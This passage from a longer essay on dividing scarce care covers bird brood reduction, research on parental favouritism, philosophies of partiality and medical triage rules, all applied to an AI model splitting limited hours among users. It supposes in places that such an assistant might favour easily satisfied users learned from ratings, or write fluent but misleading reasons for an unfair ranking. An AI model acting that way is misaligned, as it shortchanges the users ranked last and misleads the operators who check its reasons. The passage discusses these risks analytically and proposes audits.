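| Large | 79% | 61% |
| Medium | 72% | 21% |
| Small | 73% | 6% |

The mother ate the remaining 11 percent. Small chicks begged about as often as the others and got almost nothing for it.

Blue-footed booby parents show no obvious favouritism, but the result can be worse than when parents have favourites. In a brood of two, one chick, usually the elder, beats the other into submission. *Long-term insights into who benefits from brood reduction* (Drummond, Rodríguez and Ortega, 2025) reports that a dominant chick that is 20 to 25 percent underweight pecks its sibling three to five times as much as before and gets about 20 percent more food as a result. If the shortage continues, the younger chick starves, or leaves the nest and is killed by adult neighbours. The parents don't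 visibly intervene. The chicks compete by violence as well as by begging, which shows that care can be divided very unequally even when the carer treats everyone alike.

A southern yellow-billed hornbill mother seems to make the division of food more equal by staying in the nest with her chicks. *Nestling Growth and Brood Reduction in the Southern Yellow‐Billed Hornbill (Tockus leucomelas)* describes how the mother, while sealed inside the nest cavity, can feed chicks bill to bill and so help the younger ones survive. The chicks fight less while she is there. Once she leaves, they compete directly for whatever the parents bring.

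### Hatching order and brood reduction

Even before the eggs hatch, bird parents can influence which chicks will go short of food. Stanford University's *Hatching Asynchrony and Brood Reduction* explains that many birds start incubating before they have laid the last egg. The eggs then hatch a few hours to several days apart, which biologists call *hatching asynchrony*, and the first chicks get a head start. The ornithologist David Lack argued in the 1940s that this is a strategy for raising as many young as the food supply allows. Every chick survives in a good year, but in a bad year the youngest dies before it has taken much food from the others. Losing some chicks so that the rest can survive is called *brood reduction*.

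Bizberg-Barraza, Rodríguez and Drummond (2024), in *Parental overproduction allows siblicidal bird to adjust brood size*, tested this idea on 30 years of records of blue-footed boobies on a Mexican island. The chicks in a brood hatch about four days apart. Warm water usually means fewer fish within reach. In broods of two, one chick's death became sharply more likely when the sea was warmer than 27.4°C, and in 76 percent of the broods that lost a chick, the one that died was the last to hatch.

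They also calculated the second chick's value to its parents. In 60.5 percent of two-chick broods, the second chick survived without the elder dying first, making it an extra offspring. In another 5.7 percent, it survived after the elder died, making it a replacement. So about nine-tenths of its value comes from years or nests with enough food for both. The parents produce a second chick, which they may not be able to feed, because there is often enough food for both.

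Fixing the order in advance also saves effort. Bizberg-Barraza and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers lengthened or removed the gap between hatchings. Either change made dominant chicks more aggressive and led parents to bring more food, but did not alter the chance of brood reduction. With the natural gap, chicks seem to settle their ranking with less fighting.

It is less clear who benefits when a chick dies. Drummond and colleagues followed 4,677 two-chick broods, of which 71 percent fledged both chicks and 16 percent lost one. Surviving chicks from reduced broods did no better than chicks from intact broods in body condition, lifespan or number of young. Fathers showed no clear benefit either. But mothers of reduced broods had an estimated 64 percent chance of surviving to the next breeding season, against 47 percent for mothers who fledged both chicks. These estimates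 are very uncertain, and the comparison is correlational. If the comparison is right, the younger chick's death brings the elder up to an adequate condition and leaves the surplus to the mother.

Not every staggered brood works this way. *Food Allocation under Asynchronous Hatching Conditions of Great Tits (Parus major)* found that great tit parents did not selectively feed older nestlings, and rejected brood reduction as the explanation for staggered hatching in that species. Early incubation might instead protect eggs that would lose viability while waiting, or shorten the time in which predators can find the nest.

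### Experiments that separate size from hunger

Small chicks are often hungry because their siblings outcompete them, so observation alone can't easily show whether parents respond to size or hunger. Fresneau, Iserbyt and colleagues (2018), in *Size matters but hunger prevails*, separated the effects of size and hunger in 30 blue tit nests near Antwerp, each with 8 to 14 chicks. They removed the two heaviest chicks from half of the nests and the two lightest from the other half, kept them without food for 90 minutes, and temporarily replaced them with foster chicks of similar weight. They then returned the hungry pair to each nest and filmed the parents' first two feeding visits.

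The hungry pair got 66 percent of the feeds, whether its chicks were heavy or light, and the pair at the other end of the weight ranking got 12 percent. Light chicks begged for longer than heavy ones throughout (3.9 seconds against 2.6) but got no more food. So the parents responded to the large increase in begging after a missed meal, but not to the smaller, permanent difference between light and heavy chicks. The comparison chicks had missed no extra meals, but they also begged for longer when the hungry pair came back, so demand can evidently rise because others' demand has risen. This extra begging did not get them more food either.

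Hoopoes respond differently from the blue tits, which had a temporarily hungry pair but were not facing a famine. Ferrer-Pereira and colleagues put 20 to 25 dead crickets a day into 23 hoopoe nests and compared the hour or two while the crickets lasted with the rest of the day. If Caro and colleagues' pattern across species also held within a single nest, mothers should have favored the smallest chicks while food was plentiful. Their preferences did not change. Medium chicks that begged were fed about 35 percent of the time while the crickets lasted, compared with 24 percent during the rest of the day, probably because the large chicks were full sooner. Small chicks stayed at about 9 percent. When only small chicks were begging, they did slightly worse while the crickets lasted because the mother more often ate the cricket herself. Her own share of the prey rose from 5 percent to 30 percent.

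The extra food may not have lasted long enough to matter, since a mother gains little by feeding a chick today that she will have to neglect tomorrow. Some birds do change which chicks they favor. Caro and colleagues cite alpine swifts, which prefer chicks with low ultraviolet reflectance early in the season, when food is more plentiful, and chicks with high reflectance later. Still, the hoopoe result is a reason for caution about adding capacity. If an assistant ranks people badly and its owners double its computing time, the extra time will go to the next person in the same ranking, and may run out before it reaches the last.

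### How much a begging display reveals

Parents who want to feed the hungriest chick can't easily tell which one it is. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026) filmed 24 wild broods of six-day-old spotless starlings and scored 934 feeds. They graded each chick's posture from 0 (not begging) to 4 (fully stretched, back vertical). Hungrier chicks stretched more, but the times since the chicks' last meals overlapped by an average of 76 percent between any two begging postures.

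Researchers tested two chicks from each of 25 nests in the laboratory at 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. The share of displays that reached the full stretch rose from 19 to 36 to 48 percent. Chicks typically went straight to their highest posture and then relaxed, so the lower postures mostly occurred as a chick settled down and were not a reliable sign of moderate hunger. The display mainly distinguished very hungry chicks from recently fed ones.

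Parents handed over the food about four seconds after entering the nest, and on 93.5 percent of visits they fed only one chick. They favoured whichever chick begged first, regardless of its posture, though posture mattered more for chicks that begged later. Heavier chicks and chicks in better positions also got more.

This crude method can work because feeding is frequent. The average chick in these broods got food every 17 minutes during the morning peak. If a parent overlooks the hungriest chick on one visit, that chick will be hungrier and quicker to beg on the next, while the one that ate will probably beg less. Later visits can correct the mistake, as long as food keeps coming.

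### What carries over to people

Responding to requests is therefore a reasonable policy when a carer can serve nearly everyone. With 23 hours instead of 12, the assistant in the running example could give all four people what they ask for, and Dev's insistence would do no harm. Chloe would still get only one of the four hours she could use, but the assistant could offer her more later. With 12 hours, any time it gives Dev leaves less for the others.

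In a severe shortage, parent birds rely more on cues that are harder to fake, and the ones available to them mostly favour the strong. An assistant that stopped trusting people's messages could do the same if it relied instead on payment history, job title or a record of finished projects, which are all harder to fake than a plea and more common among people who are already doing well. A thermostat reading is also fairly hard to fake, but it does show who is cold, so designers should check what a cue measures as well as how reliable it is.

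Parent birds that left more surviving descendants passed on their tendencies, and a chick matters in this process only through its effect on the number of descendants. Natural selection can even favour feeding one chick to another. *Avian sibling cannibalism* reported that hoopoe mothers regularly feed their last-hatched nestlings to the older ones, a practice detected far more often in Spain (51.7 percent) than in Austria (5.9 percent). People have moral claims that play no part in natural selection, so birds' behaviour does not show that a carer *ought* to favour the strong.

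There is a moral case for helping those who would benefit most, but it needs its own argument and would not always favour the strong. Feeding a large chick may make sense for a parent because the chick is likely to survive. But an assistant that copied the hoopoe would choose Dev, who needs help least of the four and would benefit least from it.

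## Favouritism in families and when a carer may be partial

A hoopoe mother doesn't have to justify neglecting her smallest chick, but people expect a human parent to justify giving one child much more than another. The parent may answer that one child needs more. She may also help her own child before a neighbour's. This is *partiality*, which means giving someone extra weight because of one's relationship to that person, whether or not the relationship justifies it. *Favouritism* is giving one dependent more than another for reasons that do not justify the difference. An observer who only counts hours can't distinguish a response to greater need from partiality or favouritism, because in each case somebody gets more.

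### A parent with one ill child

Suppose a mother has two sons and three free hours each evening. The elder has cystic fibrosis, and his treatment at home takes two of those hours, so the younger gets one. She gives the elder more time because he needs it more. The younger son loses time he would have enjoyed, but without the treatment his brother's lungs would get worse.

A mother spends time on her sick child's treatment but none on that of the girl next door, who has the same disease. This is partiality, but hardly anyone would object to it as long as the girl has parents of her own.

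Now suppose the mother spends the third hour watching films with the elder son as well, because he is good company and the younger one sulks. This is favouritism, since the elder son's illness doesn't require that hour and being good company doesn't entitle him to the whole evening. It is easy to miss because his illness explains most of the time he gets.

One way to find it is to imagine that the boys swapped illnesses and nothing else. The two hours of treatment would move to the younger son because they depend on need, but the films would stay with the elder, so they depend on something else about him. Developers can run the same test on an assistant by swapping two users' manners or sign-up dates while keeping their needs and likely benefits fixed. If the assistant then divides its hours differently, it is responding to something other than need or benefit. The test can't show whether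 it has a good reason to do so. Swapping the elder son with the girl next door would change who gets the treatment hours too, and most people think kinship is a good reason for that.

Even a justified difference in attention can hurt the child who gets less. In *Determinants of sibling relationships in the context of mental disorders*, people who did more of the caring for a sibling with a mental disorder reported more distress, less social support, and worse relationships with both that sibling and their parents. This is only a correlation, and more severe illness could cause both the extra caring and the distress. Still, it suggests that the mother should protect the younger son's one hour rather than give it up whenever his brother has a bad day.

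### Which children parents favour

If the child who pressed hardest usually got their way, we would expect parents to favour difficult children. *Parents Favor Daughters* (2025), a meta-analysis by Alexander Jensen and McKell Jorgensen-Wells, pools the results of many earlier studies to examine whom parents favour. According to Dolan's *Parents tend to favor daughters and conscientious children, new research finds* (2025), the meta-analysis combined 2,170 effect sizes from 36 independent samples, with 19,469 participants in all. Every study compared siblings within the same family. Favoured treatment could mean more affection, less conflict, more time, more money or more freedom.

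| Characteristic | Whom parents favoured | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Daughters, slightly | Only parents reported this; children did not |
| Birth order | Older children, who got more freedom and less control | A slight overall preference for younger children disappeared once other factors came in |
| Conscientiousness | Responsible, organised children, slightly | Clearest for conflict: these children had less of it with their parents |
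| Agreeableness | Compliant, cooperative children, by a smaller margin | They did not get more money or other resources |
| Neuroticism, extraversion, openness | No consistent pattern | Fewer data |
| Temperament | No overall link | Studies defined it in very different ways |

All the differences were small, so knowing which of two siblings is more conscientious would help only a little in guessing which one the parents treat better. Both fathers and mothers tended to favour daughters, which surprised Jensen, and this preference was somewhat stronger in the United States than elsewhere. About 67 percent of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in Canada and Western Europe, according to Live Science's *Parents really do have favorites, study suggests*. Jensen compared the pooled data to a very large convenience sample, since none of the smaller studies was representative.

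Jensen's explanation is that parents favour children who are easier to parent. This fits the "child effects model" that the psychologist Richard Bell introduced in 1968, in which children shape how their parents behave as well as the reverse. A child who does what a parent asks is more pleasant to be with, and the parent responds with more warmth and less criticism. An AI system could end up with a similar preference, even though it doesn't get tired of arguing. If its developers train it on users' ratings, it may learn to do its best work for people who are easy to satisfy.

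These results complicate the idea that the most demanding dependent gets the most attention, but they don't refute it, because none of the traits in the table measures how much a child asks for. Jensen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that an agreeable child is one "who is compliant", so the trait concerns how a child responds to a parent's requests. A compliant child might ask for help with homework ten times an evening and get it every time. Warmth and lack of conflict also don't measure how much time a parent spends with a child. A parent could spend most of the evening arguing with the difficult child about bedtime, and a researcher measuring conflict would correctly record that child as less favoured.

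### What difficult children get more of

Difficult children do seem to get more of some kinds of attention, mostly negative. Jenkins and colleagues (2003) found that children's temperament was the strongest predictor of unequal treatment, and that children who expressed negative emotions more often generally received more hostility from their parents. *Parental Differential Warmth, Hostility, and Sibling Differences in Internalizing and Externalizing Behavior*, a meta-analysis by Eradus, Leijten and colleagues (2024), cites this result. It conflicts with the table, which shows no link to temperament. In *What makes a 'favourite' child?*, Reynolds (2025) suggests that "temperament" is so broad a term that pooling may have hidden the effects of particular traits. The finding on conscientiousness is consistent with Jenkins's, since it implies that less responsible children have more conflict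 with their parents than their siblings do.

Comparing twins rules out age as the reason parents treat siblings differently. In *Parental differential treatment and symptoms of child psychopathology*, the twin whom the mother disciplined more had more symptoms of anxiety, depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and more aggression and rule-breaking. But the twin whom the mother said she favoured also had more aggression and rule-breaking. So a troublesome child may get extra discipline and also be the favourite. The correlation between favouritism and bad behaviour could arise because mothers side with the twin who is struggling or because leniency makes the behaviour worse.

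An assistant could treat difficult people in a similar way. A support service might spend its longest sessions on its angriest customers but fill those sessions with identity checks, warnings and requests to stay calm. Judged by hours alone, those customers would seem to be capturing the service, although they got less of what they came for than a polite customer got in five minutes. Dev's 12 hours in the running example benefit him only because each hour is assumed to help. Anyone checking whether insistent people capture an assistant should therefore measure what the help achieved as well as how long it took.

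### Unequal treatment and behaviour problems

Eradus and colleagues asked whether the sibling who gets less warmth or more hostility also has more behaviour problems. They pooled 215 effect sizes from 13 samples, covering 7,209 pairs of siblings aged 1 to 19. If a parent scores 7 for warmth toward one child and 5 toward the other, the first child's difference score is 2 and the second's is −2. Researchers calculate a similar score for behaviour problems and then correlate the two across families. Comparing siblings in the same home mostly cancels out differences between families, such as income or neighbourhood.

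The overall correlation was small, at 0.14, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.21. If both difference scores follow bell curves centred on zero, the sibling who was treated worse would have more problems in about 55 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 by chance.

The strength depended on the type of treatment and the type of problem. *Internalizing* problems, such as anxiety and depression, are directed inward, and *externalizing* problems, such as aggression and rule-breaking, are directed at others.

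| | Internalizing problems | Externalizing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Less warmth than the sibling | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| More hostility than the sibling | 0.08 (not statistically significant) | 0.22 |

The link between hostility and externalizing problems was the strongest, at about 57 pairs in 100 on the same assumptions. Eradus and colleagues suggest that children notice hostility more easily than a lack of warmth, because yelling is hard to miss. When they made ten extreme results less extreme, the overall correlation fell to 0.13, and the general difference between hostility and warmth was no longer quite significant (p = 0.052). Hostility was still more closely linked to externalizing than to internalizing problems. They rated 8 of the 13 samples at high risk of bias.

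Other meta-analyses agree on the general pattern. Jensen and Thomsen (2024), in *Parental differential treatment of siblings linked with internalizing and externalizing behavior*, pooled 2,890 effect sizes from 26,451 participants and also found more problems of both types among less-favoured children. In a separate analysis, they found more problems in families with larger gaps in treatment, regardless of which child was favoured. *Sibling relationship quality and psychopathology of children and adolescents* (2013) had reported the same for 12,257 children. Jensen told Deseret News (2025) that when the gap is large, "even those favorite kids actually have worse outcomes", though the less-favoured child usually does worse still. If that is right, even Dev might not benefit from being favoured, at least in a workplace where he has to keep working with Ana, Ben and Chloe.

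None of this establishes that unequal treatment *causes* the problems. A boy may get shouted at more than his sister because he hits people, and the shouting may then make him more aggressive, which brings more shouting. Genes could contribute too, if a child inherits a tendency to irritability that provokes parents. And when the same mother fills in the questionnaires on both treatment and behaviour, her feelings about a child can affect her answers to each. In three of the samples, researchers measured treatment before behaviour, which helps a little, but the child's behaviour before either measurement could explain both.

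In the blue tit experiment, researchers could make two chicks hungry and watch what the parents did, but nobody can ethically assign children to be the less-loved sibling. Researchers can experiment on AI systems, for example by sending the same request in a calm voice and an angry one and comparing the answers. The family studies are therefore more useful as a source of hypotheses about AI systems than as evidence of how those systems behave.

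### Whether children think unequal treatment is fair

Children may care less about being treated differently than about the reason for it. Amanda Kowal and Laurie Kramer reported in 1997 that older siblings were more likely than younger ones to consider unequal treatment fair. Eradus and colleagues cite this finding and suggest that older children better understand why their parents treat them differently. Older children may instead approve because they benefit from the difference, for example by having a later bedtime.

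Later work by Kowal, Kramer and others linked these judgements to how children were doing. Treatment that fits a child's age or needs seems to have little effect on outcomes, whereas children who see the treatment as unfair sometimes do worse even if the actual difference is small. Eradus and colleagues call this evidence mixed. It is again uncertain which causes which, because a depressed child may be quicker to see unfairness. Jensen summarises the idea in Live Science: "if children understand why they are treated differently, then the differences don't matter." A boy who feels left out because his mother spends her evenings on his sister's homework may stop minding once he learns that his sister can't yet read well.

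Children can also be wrong about the facts. One of Jensen's daughters, aged about six, was upset that her younger sister had more dresses. When he asked her where the dresses came from, she realised that some were her own old ones. In *They always disfavor me!*, a study of about 200 pairs of teenage siblings, siblings agreed only weakly on which of them their parents favoured. Teenagers who more often felt favoured also more often felt disfavoured, so some seem to notice differences in both directions rather than hold one lasting grievance.

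ASU News' *Yes, your parents may have treated you differently* (2026) reports that children are "hypersensitive" to differences in warmth and punishment between siblings, though parents may assume they won't notice. Yet children did not report the preference for daughters that parents reported. Both findings can be true because a girl can see that her father hugged her brother and not her, but in a family with one son and one daughter she can't tell whether he favours boys, younger children or that particular boy. Such a pattern may become visible only when someone compares many families. People who use an assistant are in a worse position because they can't see what the others received. Their complaints may reveal individual mistakes, but finding systematic favouritism, including demographic bias, requires an audit across many users.

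In bluewin's *Parents tend to favor girls according to study* (2025), the sociologist Martin Diewald says that parents who give extra support to a weaker or less talented child to equalise the children's chances should be open about it, so that the siblings don't feel slighted. An assistant could similarly tell Dev that it is helping someone with a more urgent problem first, without giving Ana's name or details.

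But an explanation can make people feel better about a division without making it fair. A mother could tell her younger son that his brother needs the films because he is ill, and he might believe her. An assistant that writes fluently could make almost any ranking sound reasonable to the person ranked last. Jensen says in BYU News' *Do parents really have a favorite child?* that when a child objects, either the child lacks perspective or "you need to make some changes in your parenting". An assistant may also need to change when someone objects, so its operator should have someone other than the assistant check a sample of the reasons it gives against the division it actually made.

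### Equal treatment and treatment as an equal

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained why unequal shares can be fair. He distinguished *equal treatment*, which gives everyone the same share of something, from *treatment as an equal*, which gives everyone's interests the same concern and respect in deciding who gets what. In his example, which closely resembles the mother's case, two children have the same disease, which is killing one and making the other uncomfortable, and only one dose of medicine is left. A parent who tossed a coin would give them equal chances but not equal concern, because the dying child has far more at stake.

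Dworkin held that the basic right is to be treated as an equal. A right to equal treatment follows from it only in some cases, such as voting, where equal concern requires equal shares. Similarly, Jensen warns that parents who try hard to treat their children the same may "overlook individual needs". Equal shares each day can also add up to unequal totals over a childhood.

In the running example, equal treatment means three hours each. Ana rises from 20 to 26, Ben from 50 to 65, Chloe from 40 to 52 and Dev from 70 to 73. The total gain is 36 points, three times the gain from giving Dev all the hours. With equal shares, the assistant also doesn't have to judge anyone's need, and nobody gains by exaggerating. But Dev gains only 3 points from his three hours, and Ana would gain another 6 points from them. She is far worse off than Dev even after her equal share.

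Treatment as an equal rules out giving Dev all 12 hours for being insistent, because that would ignore what the other three lose. It probably also counts against equal shares here, unless the assistant knows too little about the four people to do better. It does not settle whether Ana's greater need or Ben's greater benefit should come first, since someone could show equal concern for both and still put either ahead.

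### Why human carers may be partial

In Dworkin's example, a parent is choosing between two of her own children. Explaining why she may put both of them ahead of a neighbour's child requires a different argument.

Bernard Williams argued in 1976 that some partiality needs no impartial justification. In an example he took from Charles Fried, a man can save only one of two people in equal danger, and one is his wife. Suppose he saves her after reflecting both that she is his wife and that morality permits saving one's wife in situations like this. Williams said the man has had "one thought too many", because his wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough. Williams thought that if people had to justify every attachment by an impartial principle before acting on it, they would lose the commitments that give them reason to go on living.

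Critics reply that the man doesn't have to think about the principle during the rescue, but it should still be true that an impartial person could accept his saving her. In his original discussion, Fried also set aside rescuers who hold an office, such as ship's captains and public health officials. A captain who filled the lifeboat with his friends would be abusing his position, however natural the impulse. An assistant that divides help among customers seems much more like the captain than the husband.

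Care ethicists defend partiality on different grounds, holding that morality begins with attending to particular people, not with principles about people in general. In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings describes a carer as absorbed in how things are for the other person and directing her energy toward that person's projects. The caring is complete only if the other person receives it and responds in some way. Noddings concluded that people have no duty to care in this full sense for distant strangers whom they could reach only by abandoning those already in their care, but that they should be ready to respond to a stranger who turns up at the door.

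This limit works for a human carer because few strangers ask for help at once. An assistant that accepts messages from anyone can receive requests from all its users at once, and each can respond to its help. Noddings's distinction between near and distant people therefore excludes almost nobody except those who have no access to the assistant or don't think to ask. It gives the assistant a reason to pay close attention to whomever it is serving, but not a way to choose between two people who write at the same time.

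Virginia Held, in *The Ethics of Care* (2006), considers a father who is also a teacher with a special gift for helping troubled children. If he counted only how much good each hour did, he might spend his evenings with his pupils and leave his own child to others. Held thinks this calculation leaves out a reason for him to be with his child, because their relationship matters in itself and he is part of it. She does not reject justice, and thinks impartial rules have their place within a wider network of caring relations. Her example works because nobody else can be this child's father, while the pupils can, at least in principle, find another good teacher.

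Robert Goodin offered a less personal account in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He argued that special duties come from other people's vulnerability to one's actions and choices, not fundamentally from promises or blood ties. Parents have strong duties to their children because the children's interests depend heavily on what those particular adults do. This explains why the mother may leave it to the parents of the girl next door to look after her, but must help if they are away and the girl starts struggling to breathe, because the girl then depends on her.

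Goodin's account therefore supports less partiality than ordinary family loyalty does. If a stranger depends on a carer as much as her own child does, and would lose as much without her, vulnerability alone gives her no reason to put her child first. Many parents would say this leaves out something important. For an institution, the omission seems more like an advantage. A hospital assigns each patient to a particular doctor because patients do better when somebody is clearly responsible for them, not because that doctor's patients matter more than anyone else's.

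### Whether an AI system may favour a long-standing user

Suppose Ruth has used the same assistant for four years to organise care for her father, who has dementia. It knows which drugs upset him, which home helps have cancelled and what the council promised. On a day when computing capacity is short, Ruth and a new user each need two hours of work on equally urgent problems. May the assistant put Ruth first because of their history?

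The best case for Ruth begins with her reliance on the assistant. She stopped keeping her own notes because the assistant was keeping them, and she turned down other services that could have learned her father's case. By Goodin's standard, she is now vulnerable to this assistant in a way the newcomer isn't. If it drops her, she could end up worse off than if she had never used it. Everyone, including the newcomer, also has reason to want an assistant that finishes what it starts, because one that abandoned a half-finished task whenever a slightly worse case appeared would be useless for long projects. Finally, the assistant already knows the case, so two hours may achieve more for Ruth than for someone whose situation it has to learn.

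These are good arguments, but they don't require the assistant to care more about Ruth. Her reliance on it, and any promise it made her, give her a claim. Their familiarity makes each hour it spends with her more useful. An impartial assistant would count both, and would give the newcomer priority if he had the stronger claim or stood to gain more. This leaves open whether four years of conversation should count for anything beyond those two reasons.

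A defender of partiality could say that a caring AI should be partial. On Held's view, a relationship isn't just a collection of claims and benefits. People who confide in an assistant for years may reasonably feel betrayed if it gives them no more weight than a stranger, and an isolated person may have no other relationship in which she comes first. Williams's argument would also have more force if future systems turn out to have attachments and interests of their own, because impartiality would then require a sacrifice from the assistant as well.

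One argument against favouring long-standing users is that it would give more to people who already had advantages, because they heard about the service early, could pay for it and found it easy to use. A newcomer might be new only because his life fell apart last week. Favouring past use would also make help depend on demand again. If time spent talking to the assistant earned priority, people would talk to it for that reason, and the company would have a motive to encourage them. Goodin objected to dependence that a stronger party can exploit, especially when the weaker party has nowhere else to go. A system that gave people more help the more they depended on it would create this kind of dependence.

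Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that partiality can also defeat its own aims when everyone practises it. Suppose two assistants have an hour each. Each could use it to gain its own client 2 points, or to gain the other's client 5 because it happens to have the relevant expertise. If both are loyal to their own clients, each client gains 2 points instead of the 5 they would gain if both assistants ignored whose client was whose.

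In the running example, moving an hour from Ana to Dev means she loses twice what he gains. If Dev were the long-standing user, the assistant could justify the move only by counting each of his points as worth more than two of hers, and more still because she is much worse off. If knowing Dev well made the assistant twice as effective at helping him, he would gain 2 points an hour, the same as Ana, but her greater need would still be a reason to put her first.

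The case against favouring people because of a shared history seems stronger for a system that divides a common pool of help among strangers. Using history only to break ties would do little harm on any one day, but newcomers would lose every tie. Once the help has been allocated, though, the system can be partial. A public defender's office should assign lawyers without favouring anyone, and each lawyer should then work wholeheartedly for her client. Similarly, an assistant can decide impartially whether Ruth gets the two hours, and if she does, spend them thinking only about her father.

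## Principles for deciding who is helped first

An assistant that divides a common pool impartially still needs a rule for dividing it, and hospitals have had to write such rules down. A triage nurse in an emergency department decides who sees a doctor now and who waits. *Emergency department triage* points out that these decisions distribute burdens as well as benefits, since every patient the nurse ranks lower has to wait longer.

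*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) describes two earlier cases of rationing. In the 1940s, an expert committee gave the new drug penicillin to American soldiers before civilians, partly based on how soon the soldiers could return to duty. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle that allocated dialysis machines considered patients' social worth as well as their prognosis, the likely course of their illness. Persad and colleagues reject the claim that such rankings are purely medical. A test can help predict how long a transplanted kidney will last, but it can't show whether ten extra years for one patient matter more than saving another who would otherwise die this week.

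### Eight rules and the objections to them

Persad and colleagues compared eight simple rules, two for each of four values: treating people equally, favouring the worst off, maximising total benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness. They call a rule *insufficient* if it leaves out something that matters, and *flawed* if it counts something that shouldn't matter. An insufficient rule can still be useful alongside others, but a flawed rule makes any combination that includes it flawed too, because irrelevant facts still influence the result.

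A donor heart can't be divided, so treating patients equally has to mean giving them equal chances of getting it. A *lottery* does this quickly, requires little knowledge about the patients and is hard to corrupt. But it is insufficient because it ignores the difference between someone who would gain 40 years and someone who would gain 4 months. *First come, first served* in practice favours people who hear about the treatment early, travel quickly and can queue without worrying about a job or a child. An assistant that releases free hours at midnight would favour similar people. Persad and colleagues call the principle flawed for this reason, although the American Thoracic Society has defended it as a natural lottery for intensive care beds.

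Emergency rooms favour the worst off by treating the *sickest first*. This rule ignores how much the treatment would achieve. Persad and colleagues' deeper objection is that it seems to assume the shortage will pass. Suppose one patient has acute liver failure and another has a liver disease that is slowly getting worse. Giving the only liver to the acute patient makes sense if another will be available when the second patient needs it. If livers are always scarce, the second patient may end up just as sick with no liver available, and the first will have got one only because they got sick sooner. Persad and colleagues therefore consider the rule flawed in principle. They prefer *youngest first*, because someone who dies at 20 has had less life than someone who dies at 70. Taken strictly, though, this would put a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old, which they think is wrong.

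Maximising total benefit can mean saving the most lives or the most years of life, and these can conflict. A hospital might have to choose between saving one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years and three 70-year-olds who would each live another 10. The first choice saves twice as many years, and the second saves three times as many people. Both rules are insufficient because they ignore who gets the benefit.

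Two principles give priority to people for their usefulness to others. *Instrumental value* favours people who will help others, such as workers who make vaccine during an epidemic. *Reciprocity* favours people who have made sacrifices, such as organ donors. Both can require intrusive inquiries into how people live, and both let officials reward conventional lives. Seattle's dialysis committees favoured parents and churchgoers, and a critic remarked that the region was a bad place for a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau to have kidney failure.

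### The complete lives system and its critics

Persad and colleagues concluded that no single rule is enough. Their proposal, the *complete lives system*, combines five of the eight: youngest first, most life-years, most lives, lotteries between roughly equal candidates and, in public health emergencies only, instrumental value. They modified youngest first so that people between about 15 and 40 get the best chance, because adolescents have plans that need a full life to carry out and have already received care and education that would be wasted if they died. They designed the system for life-saving treatments that are always scarce and said it would be premature to apply it to health care as a whole.

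Kerstein and Bognar (2010), in *Complete Lives in the Balance*, argued that giving young adults priority over infants undermines the reason for favouring the young, because if people who have had fewer years are worse off, infants are the worst off. It also weakens the usual defence against the charge of ageism. A 65-year-old who loses out to a 25-year-old would have had priority when she was 25, but an infant who loses out will never reach the favoured age.

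Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) replied in *Standing By Our Principles* that two considerations produce the curve. Investment raises a person's priority until early adulthood, and the years already lived lower it. They count only the investment everyone is entitled to receive by a given age, so a costly education earns nobody extra priority. This explains the shape of the curve but doesn't answer the complaint someone could make on the infant's behalf.

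The other main criticism is that the system gives no guidance when its principles conflict. Kerstein and Bognar imagine three 18-year-olds and one donor's heart and lungs. Giving all the organs to one patient would let that patient live to 70, while splitting them would give the other two patients two more years each. The first option gains more life-years, but the second saves more lives. Kerstein and Bognar suggest settling such conflicts by comparing how far ahead each option is, as a ratio, and choosing the one with the larger ratio. Suppose a hospital can save one person for 11 years or five people for 2 years each. Saving the one gains more life-years by 11 to 10, and saving the five saves more lives by 5 to 1, so the hospital would save the five.

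Persad and colleagues thought the organs should go to the patient who could live to 70, because only she could have a complete life. They also found a case in which comparing ratios leads to a strange result. Saving 80 people for a week each ranks above saving two people for 30 years each, because the 80 are ahead on lives by 40 to 1 and behind on life-years by only 37.5 to 1. They don't consider the lack of a formula a failure, since they meant to offer a framework for people to use with judgement. That is reasonable for a hospital committee, but software that ranks thousands of requests an hour will in effect give each principle some weight, even if nobody chose the weights, so its designers can't leave the balance between principles undecided in the same way.

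### The 2020 pandemic guidance

In March 2020, when hospitals in Italy and South Korea were already short of beds, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues ranked the same four values in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, putting maximising benefit first. This meant treating patients who could recover with help before those who would probably die anyway or recover without it.

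| Rule | Persad and colleagues, 2009 | Emanuel and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Include | Use between patients with similar prognoses |
| First come, first served | Exclude | Do not use |
| Sickest first | Exclude | Use where it also maximises benefit |
| Youngest first | Include, modified | Use where it also maximises benefit |
| Most lives | Include | Highest priority |
| Most life-years | Include | Use between patients with similar chances of survival |
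| Instrumental value | Only in some public health emergencies | Priority for health workers |
| Reciprocity | Only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses | Tiebreaker, for example for research volunteers |

Emanuel and colleagues preferred lotteries to queues partly because queues would draw crowds during an epidemic and exclude people who fell ill late because they had followed public health advice. They added that when doctors have little time and information, drawing lots between roughly similar patients is better than trying to make finer predictions. Current AI models do not treat lotteries consistently. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found that models tend to choose at random where people favour the patient less to blame for the illness, but *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that models rarely choose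 a coin flip when offered one.

Priorities also differed by treatment. Older people came soon after health workers for vaccines because the disease was most dangerous to them. But younger patients might come first for ventilators because they were more likely to survive with one. Emanuel and colleagues thought it right to take a ventilator from one patient to save another with better prospects. An assistant would have a much weaker case for stopping halfway through helping Ruth with her father's care to help someone else, because much less is usually at stake.

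They also suggested that hospitals have triage officers who are not treating the patients make these decisions, so that bedside doctors don't have to. A public defender's office divides roles in a similar way.

### Three ways to divide the 12 hours

Nobody in the running example is essential to anyone else's survival, so social usefulness doesn't affect who is helped first. The other three values each suggest a way of dividing the assistant's 12 hours. Equal treatment gives everyone 3 hours. To maximise total benefit, the assistant helps whoever gains most per hour until that person can use no more, then moves on to the next. To give strict priority to the worst off, it always helps whoever is worst off at that moment and can still use help. Ana therefore gets 10 hours, which is all she can use and brings her level with Chloe. Chloe gets the remaining 2.

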